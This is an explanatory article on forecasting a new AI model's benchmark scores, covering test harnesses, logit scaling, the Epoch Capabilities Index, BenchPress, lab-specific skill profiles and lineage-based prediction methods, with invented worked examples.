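# Forecasting a new AI model's benchmark scores from its lab's record and from earlier models

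## What does it mean to forecast a new model's benchmark score?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks for AI models, such as science questions, mathematics problems or bugs to fix in a computer program. The companies that build large language models, called labs, publish benchmark scores with nearly every new model, and outside organisations rerun many of the same tests. Forecasting a score means stating, before it is published, how likely each possible score is. The forecaster can use the scores of the lab's earlier models and of comparable models from other labs, and sometimes a few results the new model already has on other tests.

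Several groups want these forecasts. Evaluators want to know which tests they can skip. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) counts 40 rows of language benchmarks in the release of Qwen3.5 and 43 in that of Kimi K2.5, both recent models, and estimates that further evaluations can cost up to thousands of dollars and take up to several days. Developers who tie stronger safeguards to a threshold of dangerous capability need to guess well before the tests whether the next model will cross it, because safeguards take time to build. People who forecast AI progress as a whole use scores as checkpoints, because a view about the pace of progress is hard to test if it never predicts a number for the next model.

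### What a score depends on

A benchmark score is the share of the benchmark's tasks that a model gets right under stated test conditions. The definition includes the conditions because changing them can affect the score as much as changing the model does. Most of these conditions are part of the harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and limits used in the test.

The harness matters little on simple question-and-answer tests. The research organisation Epoch AI tried several prompts and sampling settings with one model on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and repeated runs of an unchanged set-up varied about as much. The harness matters more when the model works as an agent, running commands and editing files over many steps. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested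 GPT-5.4, at one setting of reasoning effort, on 39 tasks in which an agent must rerun the code of a scientific paper and reproduce its results. The model solved 94.9% of the tasks in a harness named Codex CLI and 51.3% in one named CORE-Agent. The 95% intervals are wide because there were so few tasks (83% to 99%, and 36% to 66%), but they do not overlap.

A forecaster cannot correct for this by subtracting a fixed number of points for a weak harness, because the effect of a harness depends on the model. In the same experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task in CORE-Agent, where GPT-5.4 did so badly, but only 82.1% in a third harness, OpenCode.

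Settings other than prompts and tools also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that removing the limits on computing resources raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, by 6 percentage points, with the same model, harness and tasks. Evaluators can't always find the cause of a difference. Anthropic reported a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond for its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs and attributed the gap to evaluation settings, but could not say which ones. Early independent scores for new open models may also be too low because of poor hosting. Epoch AI found that hosting companies serve recent open models noticeably worse than established ones, with cut-off answers and failed requests.

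ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small unfamiliar games, is a more extreme case. Its score is also a percentage, but it measures how few actions a model needs compared with people, not the share of tasks solved. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% at maximum reasoning effort in the Standard harness, which is the same for every lab. At low effort it scored 17.5%, oddly less than the 35.2% it scored with reasoning effort set to none. In a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for keeping the model's earlier reasoning, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort level.

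After Astra's launch, its widely reported score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 was compared with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from a different harness, the Standard one, and acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage made the same mistake. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that changing two settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. A forecast of Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score that didn't specify the harness would have had at least two correct answers, 37 points apart.

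### The logit

A score cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, and near either end it barely moves. Epoch AI notes that models of widely different strength all score about the same there. A gain of five points therefore means one thing at 50% and something else at 94%. Forecasters deal with this by working in logits. The logit of a score is the natural logarithm of the score divided by its shortfall from 100%:

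$$\text{logit}(s) = \ln\frac{s}{100-s}$$

A score of 50% has a logit of 0, since the score and the shortfall are equal. The logit is about 1.1 at 75% and about 2.9 at 95%. Scores below 50% have negative logits, such as −1.1 for 25%. Adding 1.1 to the logit triples the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so successive steps of that size raise a score from 50% to 75%, then to 90%, then to only 96.4%. Using logits also keeps a forecast's range between 0% and 100%. A range of ten points either side of 95% extends to an impossible 105%, but a range of one logit either side runs from 87.5% to 98.1%.

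OpenAI's scores on ARC-AGI-3 show the effect of measuring gains in logits instead of points. In the Standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra 62.7%. The first gain was 7 points and the second 55, which looks like a sudden leap, but in logits both gains were about 3.0. These three models were picked after the results were known, so they don't establish a general rule, and nobody should extrapolate from them with any confidence. Still, a forecaster working in logits would have had some reason to expect 62.7%, while one working in points would have had almost none. Replacing Astra's 62.7% with the 99.9% it scored in a different harness raises the second gain from 3.0 logits to 9.4, and the harness accounts for the whole increase.

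Scores of exactly 0% and 100% have no logit, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos first move them slightly inward. On a multiple-choice test with four options, the practical floor is the guessing rate of 25%, not zero. Models can still score lower, and Epoch AI recorded three between 13% and 15% on GPQA Diamond because they did not put their answers in the required format. Ratings with no upper limit, such as those computed from head-to-head comparisons, need no logit.

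### Prior, cohort and residual

A forecaster's prior is their probability distribution over the new model's possible scores before any of its results are known. The cohort is the set of earlier models whose scores the forecaster uses for comparison.

In an invented example, a lab called Alder has released three models, which scored 40%, 55% and 68% on the same benchmark in the same harness. In logits those scores are −0.41, 0.20 and 0.75, so the gains were 0.61 and 0.55. Another gain of about that size would put the next model, Alder-4, near 79%. A forecaster might centre the prior there and assign a 90% probability to a score between 64% and 89%. The cohort here is Alder's own three models. A forecaster who instead used every model released by any lab in the past six months would have a different cohort and very likely a different prior, and neither choice is obviously wrong.

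Once a model's score is known, its residual is the gap, in logits, between that score and the one predicted from an estimate of its general capability. If Alder-4's general capability predicted a score of 75% and the model scored 80%, the residual would be 1.39 minus 1.10, or about 0.29. A residual of that size on one benchmark may be luck. But if the residuals for one lab's models were in the same direction release after release, a forecaster would have reason to consider which lab made a model as well as how capable it is.

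### Two kinds of lineage

"Earlier models" can mean two things, and the two differ more often than one might expect. A model's lab lineage consists of the same developer's earlier models, whether or not the new model was developed from them. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol belong to the lab lineage of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, and an outsider can say so without knowing how OpenAI trained it.

A model's derivation lineage consists of the models whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) a developer used to make it. The developer either fine-tunes a finished model, which means training it further, or merges several models into one. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) treat these links as a family tree in which a merged model has more than one parent. Such trees are easiest to draw for open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

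Composer 2, a programming model from the company Cursor, has different ancestors in its derivation lineage and its lab lineage. It derives from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained Kimi K2.5 further, first on a large amount of text that was mostly code and then by trial and error on programming tasks. Composer 2's predecessor in the lab lineage is Composer 1.5, which it beat by 37% on Cursor's in-house benchmark, according to Rush in *A technical report on Composer 2*. The next release, Composer 2.5, started from the same Kimi checkpoint. Cursor is also training a much larger model from scratch, and the Composer series will be part of that model's lab lineage but not its derivation lineage.

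The two kinds of lineage give different reasons to expect similar scores. A fine-tuned model starts with everything its parent had learned. A model trained from scratch shares no weights with the lab's previous model, but the lab may carry over staff, data, training methods and its view of which tests matter. Outsiders often cannot tell which kind of lineage a closed model has.

### Three moments of forecasting

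How much the lab's record can contribute depends on what else the forecaster knows, and that changes as a release approaches.

Before any announcement, the forecaster knows only the lab and a rough release date, not what sort of model is coming. The evidence is the lab's past scores, the time between its releases, its competitors' recent scores, and the benchmark's history. If Alder, the invented lab, might release either a flagship or a small, cheap model, the prior for "Alder's next model" should have two peaks, one near 79% and another well below it.

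An announcement gives the model's name and tier, meaning its place in the lab's range from small and cheap to large and expensive. Knowing the tier removes one of the humps from the forecast. The forecaster can now compare the model with earlier ones of the same tier, and may also learn its price or its parent model. Tiers are hard to compare between labs, however. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, Cursor cites 73.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's smallest tier, and 74.9% for GPT-5, then OpenAI's flagship. People outside the lab can also remain at this stage for a while. OpenAI opened Astra to a limited set of organisations first, so most others had a name and the developer's claims before they could run their own tests.

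Once some of a new model's scores are public, forecasters can use these seed scores to estimate its general strength and predict its remaining scores from that estimate. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, one such estimate, requires at least four results. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested how much seed scores help on 27 models. For each model, they fitted their predictor only to models released earlier, revealed a few of the new model's scores at random, and predicted the rest. The median error was 9.20 points with one seed score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. They conclude that a handful of seed scores helps more than data from additional earlier models would.

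The direction of that result is plausible, but its size probably overstates how well the method works. The pooled error counts each revealed score as a perfect prediction. For a model with 25 known scores, ten of them revealed, the median error over all 25 would be the third-smallest of the fifteen real errors. Predicting from randomly revealed scores is also easier than predicting at a launch, where the developer chooses which scores to show. Epoch AI warns that developers may pick the ones that make the model look better.

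### One model, or the best model by a date

Forecasting a new model's score on an established benchmark is easy to confuse with related problems, such as forecasting a familiar model's score on a new benchmark. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) studied the second problem. They gave GPT-5 only a written description of a test and its set-up and had it predict the scores of two older models. Its predictions were off by about 15 points on average. That figure is a poor guide to the error for a new model on an established benchmark, because there the forecaster can see what dozens of other models scored.

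The more common confusion is between a new model's score and the best score any model will have reached by the end of the year. The best score to date can't fall, while a new model may well do worse than its predecessor. The best score also depends on every lab that releases a model in time. Suppose that four labs will each release one model this year, and that each model has a 30% chance of passing 80%. If the four outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one model passes is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. If they depend entirely on the same advances, so that all pass or none does, the chance is still 30%. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate how correlated the labs' results are to predict the best score, but not to predict the score of one named model.

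Release dates and harnesses widen the gap further. A model delayed until January doesn't count toward a forecast of the best score by the end of December, even if it scores exactly what was forecast for it. Unless the question specifies a harness, the best score is also the maximum across harnesses. On ARC-AGI-3, that was the difference between 62.7% and 99.9%.

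## How does a capability estimate become a predicted score?

A forecaster who has estimated a new model's general capability still needs a rule for turning that number into a percentage on a particular benchmark. The usual rule is an S-shaped curve called the logistic. It uses the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D and the benchmark's slope a:

$$\text{predicted score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

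The formula subtracts the difficulty from the capability and multiplies the difference by the slope. The result is the logit of the predicted score, which the rest of the formula converts to a percentage. When capability equals difficulty, the logit is 0 and the predicted score is 50%. A benchmark's difficulty is therefore the capability at which a model should get half the tasks right, which is why models and benchmarks can share one scale.

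The slope is how much a model's predicted score rises, in logits, for each additional point of capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year on the index since September 2024. At that pace, the same improvement takes two and a half years on WeirdML and less than one on ARC-AGI.

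A benchmark's slope depends partly on how much its questions vary in difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that questions of nearly equal difficulty separate models sharply, but only within a narrow range of capability. Questions of very mixed difficulty cover a wider range, but the results are noisier because there are fewer questions at each level.

### Fitting capability, difficulty and slope together

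The ECI infers C, D and a, which can't be observed directly, from a large table of scores in which most cells are empty. This is possible because some models have taken the same tests. Suppose that model P scored 80% on an easy test and model R scored 40% on a hard one. Those scores can't be compared directly, but if model Q scored 90% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one, then Q is stronger than P and R is stronger than Q. R is therefore the strongest of the three, even though its score is half of P's.

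Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. They then adjusted all these numbers together to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values.

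The current index uses a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each estimate rather than a single value. Epoch AI assumes that scores vary randomly around the logistic curve, by an amount that differs between benchmarks and shrinks near 0% and 100%. The index includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. The fit does not use training compute, release date or the organisation that made the model, so if one lab's models do unusually well on a benchmark, that has to show up in the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted scores.

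The curve fits most benchmarks fairly well. Ho and colleagues report an average R² (the share of the variation in scores that the curve explains) of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. These figures compare the curve with scores it was fitted to, so they probably overstate how well it forecasts new ones. Ho and colleagues also warn that the fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. Overestimating a benchmark's difficulty makes the predicted scores of strong new models too low.

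### A scale without a natural unit

Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. So does doubling all the capabilities and difficulties and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore has to fix the scale by convention, and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the original paper, these models were at 1.81 and 2.65, so one old unit equals roughly 24 new points.

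*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that fixing two models settles the scale's units but doesn't show that equal distances on it are equal gains in ability. The spacing depends on the choice of a logistic curve. Other S-shaped curves can fit the same scores about as well but would space the models differently. If every benchmark could have a curve of its own shape, the scores would determine only the order of the models. The essay adds that a change in the tests may partly explain the apparent acceleration of AI progress in 2024. Benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average, though the essay acknowledges that its evidence is far from conclusive. Epoch AI, by contrast, holds that a ten-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on its scale.

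A forecaster can mostly ignore that dispute. To predict a score, the forecaster needs models with similar capability estimates to get similar scores on the benchmark, and needs the curve to have the right shape in the range where it is used. Equal steps of capability don't have to mean equal steps of anything else.

The second requirement is harder to meet for a model stronger than any yet tested. Suppose models with capabilities of 140 and 145 scored 10% and 30% on an invented benchmark. For a model at 142.5, a logistic curve through both points predicts 18%, and two standard lopsided S-curves through the same points predict 18% and 19%, so the choice of curve hardly matters between the tested models. For a model at 150, the logistic curve predicts 62%, and the other two predict 70% and 53%. We can't yet tell from the data which curve is right, and new flagship models often fall in the range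 where the predictions differ.

### From one predicted score to a range

Suppose a forecaster estimates the capability of Alder-4, a model from the invented lab Alder, at 155, with a standard deviation of 3, and wants to predict its score on a second invented benchmark with difficulty 150 and slope 0.15. The model's capability is 5 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and multiplying that gap by the slope gives a logit of 0.75, or a score of 68%.

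The error in the capability estimate passes through the same formula. A standard deviation of 3 capability points becomes 3 × 0.15 = 0.45 logits on this benchmark. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.58 logits, either side of the prediction. The interval runs from 0.17 to 1.33 logits, which corresponds to scores of about 54% to 79%.

That range would be right only if every model with a capability of 155 scored exactly 68%. Real models scatter around the curve, so the forecaster must also allow for Alder-4's residual. Let the residuals on this benchmark have a standard deviation of 0.72 logits. If the two errors are independent, their squares add:

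$$\sqrt{0.45^2 + 0.72^2} \approx 0.85$$

The 80% interval now extends 1.09 logits either side and runs from about 42% to 86%.

A better capability estimate would hardly narrow the interval. Even if the forecaster knew that Alder-4's capability was exactly 155, the interval would still run from 46% to 84%. Most of the uncertainty is about how this model will do on this specific benchmark, given its general capability. Any pattern in the residuals that a forecaster could learn beforehand would therefore improve the forecast more than further work on C. Errors in C matter somewhat more on a steeper benchmark, since the same three points equal 0.63 logits at ARC-AGI's slope.

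The invented numbers are fairly close to real ones. Epoch AI puts Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2. That model has published scores, so a forecaster guessing the capability of an untested model should be less certain. The residual of 0.72 logits may be somewhat large. It amounts to about 18 percentage points when the expected score is 50%, whereas Epoch AI's fit starts from an assumption centred on 10 points, or 0.4 logits. With a residual of 0.4 logits, the interval would be 49% to 82%. Both calculations treat the benchmark's difficulty and slope as known, but they aren't known for a new benchmark.

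### BenchPress: predicting scores from other scores

Unlike the ECI, which gives each model one number, Zeng and Papailiopoulos's method, BenchPress, gives each model several and doesn't use a published capability scale. It uses a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with scores collected from release posts, technical reports and public leaderboards. The table has 2,604 scores, which fill 23.3% of its cells. Because these scores come from different harnesses, BenchPress predicts the score that would be publicly reported for a model, which might differ from the result of a controlled test.

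BenchPress first converts percentage scores to logits. It then rescales each benchmark's column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores doesn't dominate. In these rescaled units it predicts the result of model m on benchmark b as

$$\hat{x}_{mb} = \bar{x} + (\bar{x}_m - \bar{x}) + (\bar{x}_b - \bar{x}) + u_{m1}v_{b1} + u_{m2}v_{b2}$$

The first term is the average of the whole table. The next two are offsets for how far the model's and the benchmark's results lie above or below that average. The last two terms allow for models that are strong on some kinds of test and weak on others. Each u is a trait of the model, and each v is that trait's weight on the benchmark. Nobody chooses the traits in advance. The computer holds the v values fixed while it finds the best u values, then does the reverse, and repeats until the predictions settle.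 It then undoes the rescaling and converts the logits back into percentages.

The logistic link has a simpler version of the same structure. In logits, it predicts aC − aD, which is one trait (C) times one weight (a) plus an offset for the benchmark (−aD). BenchPress lets models differ in more ways. It describes the table as governed by two numbers per model, but its final predictor fits three because it adds an offset for each model to the two traits.

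To measure accuracy, the authors hid a random half of each model's known scores, fitted the method to everything else and compared its predictions with the hidden half. The median error was 4.6 percentage points. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, the completed table ranked them correctly 92.1% of the time.

The 4.6-point error comes from a test of filling gaps in a table, which is much easier than forecasting an untested model, so it is not the error to expect before a launch. The average model in the table has 31 scores, so BenchPress typically had about 15 results from the model it was predicting. It also had the scores of models released later. Without any scores for a new model, BenchPress can't estimate the model's offset or traits. It can only use the benchmark's average over earlier models, which would be far too low for a new flagship.

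### Forecasting before any scores exist

Without scores, a forecaster has to estimate capability from something else. The early work of 2024 mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed in training. David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* related compute to results on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), Owen could predict the average over many tasks but not the score on an individual one.

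Compute also doesn't account for improvements in how labs train. Ho and colleagues estimated the effect of compute on capability within each of three families of Meta's Llama models, where the training recipe stayed the same. On average, ten times the compute raised capability by about 0.39 units on their scale, or roughly 9 ECI points. Better methods added about 0.3 units a year at constant compute, or roughly 7 points, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5 units. A forecaster who knew a new model's compute exactly would therefore still have to guess how much better its recipe was than last year's.

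In *Observational scaling laws and the predictability of language model performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto tried to work around differences between training recipes by compressing models' scores on standard benchmarks into a few general measures of capability, which they used to predict other results. Within one family of models, they could relate these measures to compute and so predict a larger model's scores before anyone tested it, but they still needed scores from smaller models in that family. According to Pimpale and colleagues, the method can't predict a new family's scores from compute alone because it doesn't account for advances in training between families. It is more useful to a developer that has just trained small versions of its next model than to an outsider.

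Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods that need no scores from the new model. Each starts from either training compute or the release date. Two predict the benchmark score directly, while the other four first predict a measure of general capability and then convert it to a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve. The capability measure is either the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, or the first principal component, the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation among models.

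They tested the routes on 38 models and six benchmarks by fitting each route to older models and predicting newer ones. These are the root-mean-square errors in percentage points for models at the frontier:

| Starting point | Directly to the score | Through Elo | Through the first component |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Both two-step routes predicted better when they started from release date than from compute, probably because the date reflects better methods as well as more compute. This ranking is uncertain because only a few models count as frontier models and some of the test periods lasted just two months.

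For their real forecasts, the authors used the date to predict Elo and Elo to predict the score, because labs no longer publish the training compute of most frontier models and not all of those models have the benchmark scores that the first component needs. In early 2025 they forecast scores for January 2026, both for a simple harness and for the best available one. On SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark, these forecasts were 54% and 87%. They based the gap on one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored about 33% in their simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one. On Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the two forecasts were 55% and 66%. They also forecast 0.73 on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research where 1 is the level of human experts.

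The scores that Cursor cites for GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 allow a rough check of the SWE-bench forecasts for January 2026. Both models came out in the second half of 2025 and scored between 73% and 75%, well above the lower forecast. These scores don't refute that forecast, because it was for one simple harness. They don't settle the higher forecast either, because another model may have held the record by January. A fair check would compare the higher forecast with the best result at that date, and would rerun the newer models in the original simple harness to test the lower one.

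The paper says its forecasts were probably too low, because it fitted them almost entirely to models that predate reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). A date-based forecast assumes progress will continue at its old pace. Epoch AI now finds the best reasoning models have gained 14 ECI points a year, against 6 for models without such training. A forecaster who assumed 6 points when the true gain was 14 would be 8 points too low after one year. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.15, that means predicting 50% for a model that scores about 77%.

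### Is one dimension enough?

If each model has one capability number and every benchmark has a positive slope, the logistic link always predicts a higher score for the model with the higher number. Actual scores don't always follow that order. GPT-6 Astra has a higher ECI than Claude Fable 5, but in OpenAI's own table it scores 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard expert questions) with tools allowed, while Fable 5 scores 63.8%.

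Residuals make a reversal like this unsurprising. If two hypothetical models are five points apart in capability and the benchmark has a slope of 0.15, the stronger one has an expected lead of 0.75 logits. If each model also has an independent residual with a standard deviation of 0.72 logits, the weaker one will score higher almost one time in four. One reversal therefore doesn't show that a forecaster needs a second capability number for each model. A second number helps only if reversals follow a pattern that the forecaster can use.

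Two published figures seem to differ on how strong such patterns are. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that two components explain more than 90% of the variation among models. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explains about half. The first figure covers one more component than the second, but a large gap remains when only first components are compared, because the first component alone explains between 78% and 90% in BenchPress's data.

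Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of data. Zeng and Papailiopoulos computed their percentages on blocks of the table with no empty cells. The block with the most models had 42 models but only 4 benchmarks, and the one with the most benchmarks had 13 benchmarks but only 6 models. Two components can easily explain most of the variation in such small blocks. Six models, for example, can differ from their average in at most five independent ways, however many benchmarks they take. Epoch AI analysed a wider table, limited to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled each empty cell with a weighted average from the five nearest neighbours. A wider table can include more specialised skills and more noise, and the filled-in values add errors of their own. Neither percentage is a general measure of how many dimensions AI capability has.

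For a forecaster, predicting hidden scores is the more relevant test. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried a simpler completion method with different numbers of components and found the smallest error with two. Two also worked best in logits when they left a group of newer models out of the fitting data and predicted those models' scores from older models and some of the newer models' own results. A second component therefore seems to add some useful information, though perhaps not much. In Epoch AI's analysis, the second component mostly tracks a skill profile typical of Anthropic's models, and it barely stood out from what random data would produce.

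Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which are a partial remedy for forecasters who care about one field. For mathematics and software, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates the models' capabilities using only that field's benchmarks. If Alder-4 had a general ECI of 155 but a mathematics ECI of 160, its predicted score on a mathematics benchmark with the difficulty and slope used above would rise from 68% to 82%. The domain indices aren't suitable for projecting long-term progress, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. A model also needs at least two scores in a field to get a domain index, so before its launch a forecaster would have to guess the difference between its general and domain indices from earlier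 models.

Researchers have built a Bayesian version of the index with four skill axes, which they interpret as abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge, work as an agent, and older question-and-answer tests. Their table of scores was only about 6% full, and many combinations of skills could explain the same scores, so repeated runs at first produced different axes. The runs produced consistent axes only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that each release in a model family probably improves on the last, and by more after a longer gap. The finished version predicted left-out scores considerably better than a one-axis index did. Most of that gain came from the extra axes, but the added assumptions, including the one about model families, also helped.

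## How much does the lab or the parent model tell us?

Most of the uncertainty in the forecast for Alder-4 came from its residual, which the lab's earlier models may help predict. The lab offset is the part of the residual that a lab's models share on a given benchmark.

The lab's record can also help a forecaster estimate general capability before a new model has any scores, since some labs may train more capable models than others with the same computing power. Such an advantage isn't evidence of a lab offset, because a lab whose models are better at everything has higher capability estimates, and its residuals may still average zero.

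### A skill profile shared by Claude models

The clearest sign of a lab offset comes from Greg Burnham's analysis for Epoch AI, the one that found a second component typical of Anthropic's models. Seven benchmarks carry over 80% of that component's weight:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---:|
| The Agent Company | simulated office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | operating a computer | 0.37 |
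| OSWorld | operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | predicting simple physics from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | understanding video | −0.35 |

A model with a high value on this component does better at agent tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than its general capability suggests. The five models with the highest values were all Anthropic's, from the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five with the lowest were all OpenAI's, including GPT-5 and three models of the GPT-4o series. Such a clean separation is striking because the calculation used only scores, not who made each model.

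A forecaster at the end of 2025 could have used these weights to raise the forecast for the next Claude model slightly on OSWorld and lower it slightly on FrontierMath Tier 4. The weights might also help with a new benchmark that no Claude model had been tested on, if it resembled one of the seven.

Burnham himself calls the component "borderline significant". He filled empty cells using similar models, which may also have exaggerated the pattern. If a Claude model's nearest neighbours were mostly other Claude models, filling its gaps from them would have made Claude models look more alike than they are. The ten models at the two ends also amount to fewer than ten separate pieces of evidence, because they include two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two of GPT-4o.

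Burnham thinks Anthropic produced this profile on purpose by concentrating on agentic coding. He says benchmark scores could rise together either because a single underlying ability drives them all or because labs work on many unrelated skills at once. If labs have to work on each skill separately, their priorities shape their models' offsets, and anyone who knows those priorities can use them to help forecast the next model's scores. Burnham regards the Claude profile as only weak evidence for the second explanation.

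Models from the same company also resemble each other on individual questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. Among 349 models evaluated on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, being from the same company was associated with an agreement rate about 6.6 percentage points higher. The difference was 2.2 points in a second dataset of 71 models, and 2.1 points but not statistically significant in a third of only 20. These results support the idea that a lab influences its models in consistent ways, but they don't give the size of any offset, because two models can agree on the questions they both get wrong and still have very different scores.

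### Efficiency before any scores exist

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It relates each model's logit score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, to the model's training compute, release period and company. Ten times the compute raised the logit score by 0.79. The company accounted for 14% to 34% of the variation in scores, depending on the set of models analysed. Another 32% to 47% was specific to individual models and remained unexplained.

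By one estimate, DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft used it 60.5 times as efficiently. At 0.79 logits for each tenfold increase in compute, the gap between those two companies is about 1.1 logits, enough to move a score from 50% to 75%. A forecast based on a model's compute that ignores its developer could therefore be far off.

A forecaster who took the maker into account could still be wrong by a lot. Even after adjustment for company and period, major developers' models at the 90th percentile of efficiency turned compute into scores 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, a gap of about 1.3 logits. If these differences are normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 0.5 logits, or 12 percentage points for a model expected to score 50%.

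Which company built a model also seems to matter less for flagships than for small models. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute, and find the most impressive efficiency gains among smaller models. For a new flagship, the lab's training budget may be more informative than the efficiency of its earlier models.

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, tested whether such differences improve forecasts. They worked with model families, each a series of models of different sizes, such as Llama 3. Their method assumes that benchmark scores reflect a few underlying skills. For a model with s parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) trained on t tokens (pieces of text), the level of skill k in family i is

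$$\theta_{ik} = \alpha_{ik} + \beta_{k1}\log s + \beta_{k2}\log t + \beta_{k3}\log s\,\log t$$

The β values are the same for every family, so extra size and data raise a skill in the same way in all of them. The starting level α accounts for everything else about a family, such as the quality of its data. Because only α differs between families, a single small model from a family is enough to estimate it.

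In the main test, the researchers fitted each method to other families and to the smallest model of one target family, then predicted the scores of the target family's larger models. On one set of six benchmarks, a single curve for all families, based only on compute, had an average error of 7.8 percentage points. Giving each family its own starting level reduced the error to 4.9 points, and the best version of Sloth reduced it to 4.1. On a second set of six benchmarks, the three methods had errors of 4.9, 3.8 and 2.9 points, respectively.

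This is good evidence that a family's record helps, because the errors are in points and come from models the method hadn't seen. In the simpler compute-based method, giving each family its own starting level cut the error on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 12.4 points to 5.7, but raised it on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 6.4 to 9.0. If families differ little on a benchmark, a starting level estimated from one small model may mostly reflect chance variation in that model's score.

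The setting was also easier than forecasting a lab's next generation, because the forecaster already had a model from the same family, probably trained in much the same way. For the first model of a new family, the forecaster would have to guess the starting level from the lab's previous families, and *Sloth*'s main test doesn't measure how well that works.

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models*, also found that the model family matters. They trained a predictor on the scores and design details of 72 models, and family was among the details that most influenced its predictions, along with the amount of training data and the number of parameters. But a detail can influence predictions without making them more accurate. For large models with no known scores, the method's root-mean-square error was about 17 points, against 14 for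 a conventional scaling law. With two known scores per model, the error fell to about 12 points.

### What a parent model adds

Tamura and colleagues tested how well derivation lineage predicts the scores of fine-tuned and merged models, using 2,934 open models and about 21,000 questions from six benchmarks.

Their method gives each model u a short list of numbers, m_u, and each question i another list, x_i. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and applies the logistic curve to get the probability of a right answer. To include the family tree, it adds a penalty whenever related models have different lists:

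$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{u,v} A_{uv}\,\lVert m_u - m_v\rVert^2$$

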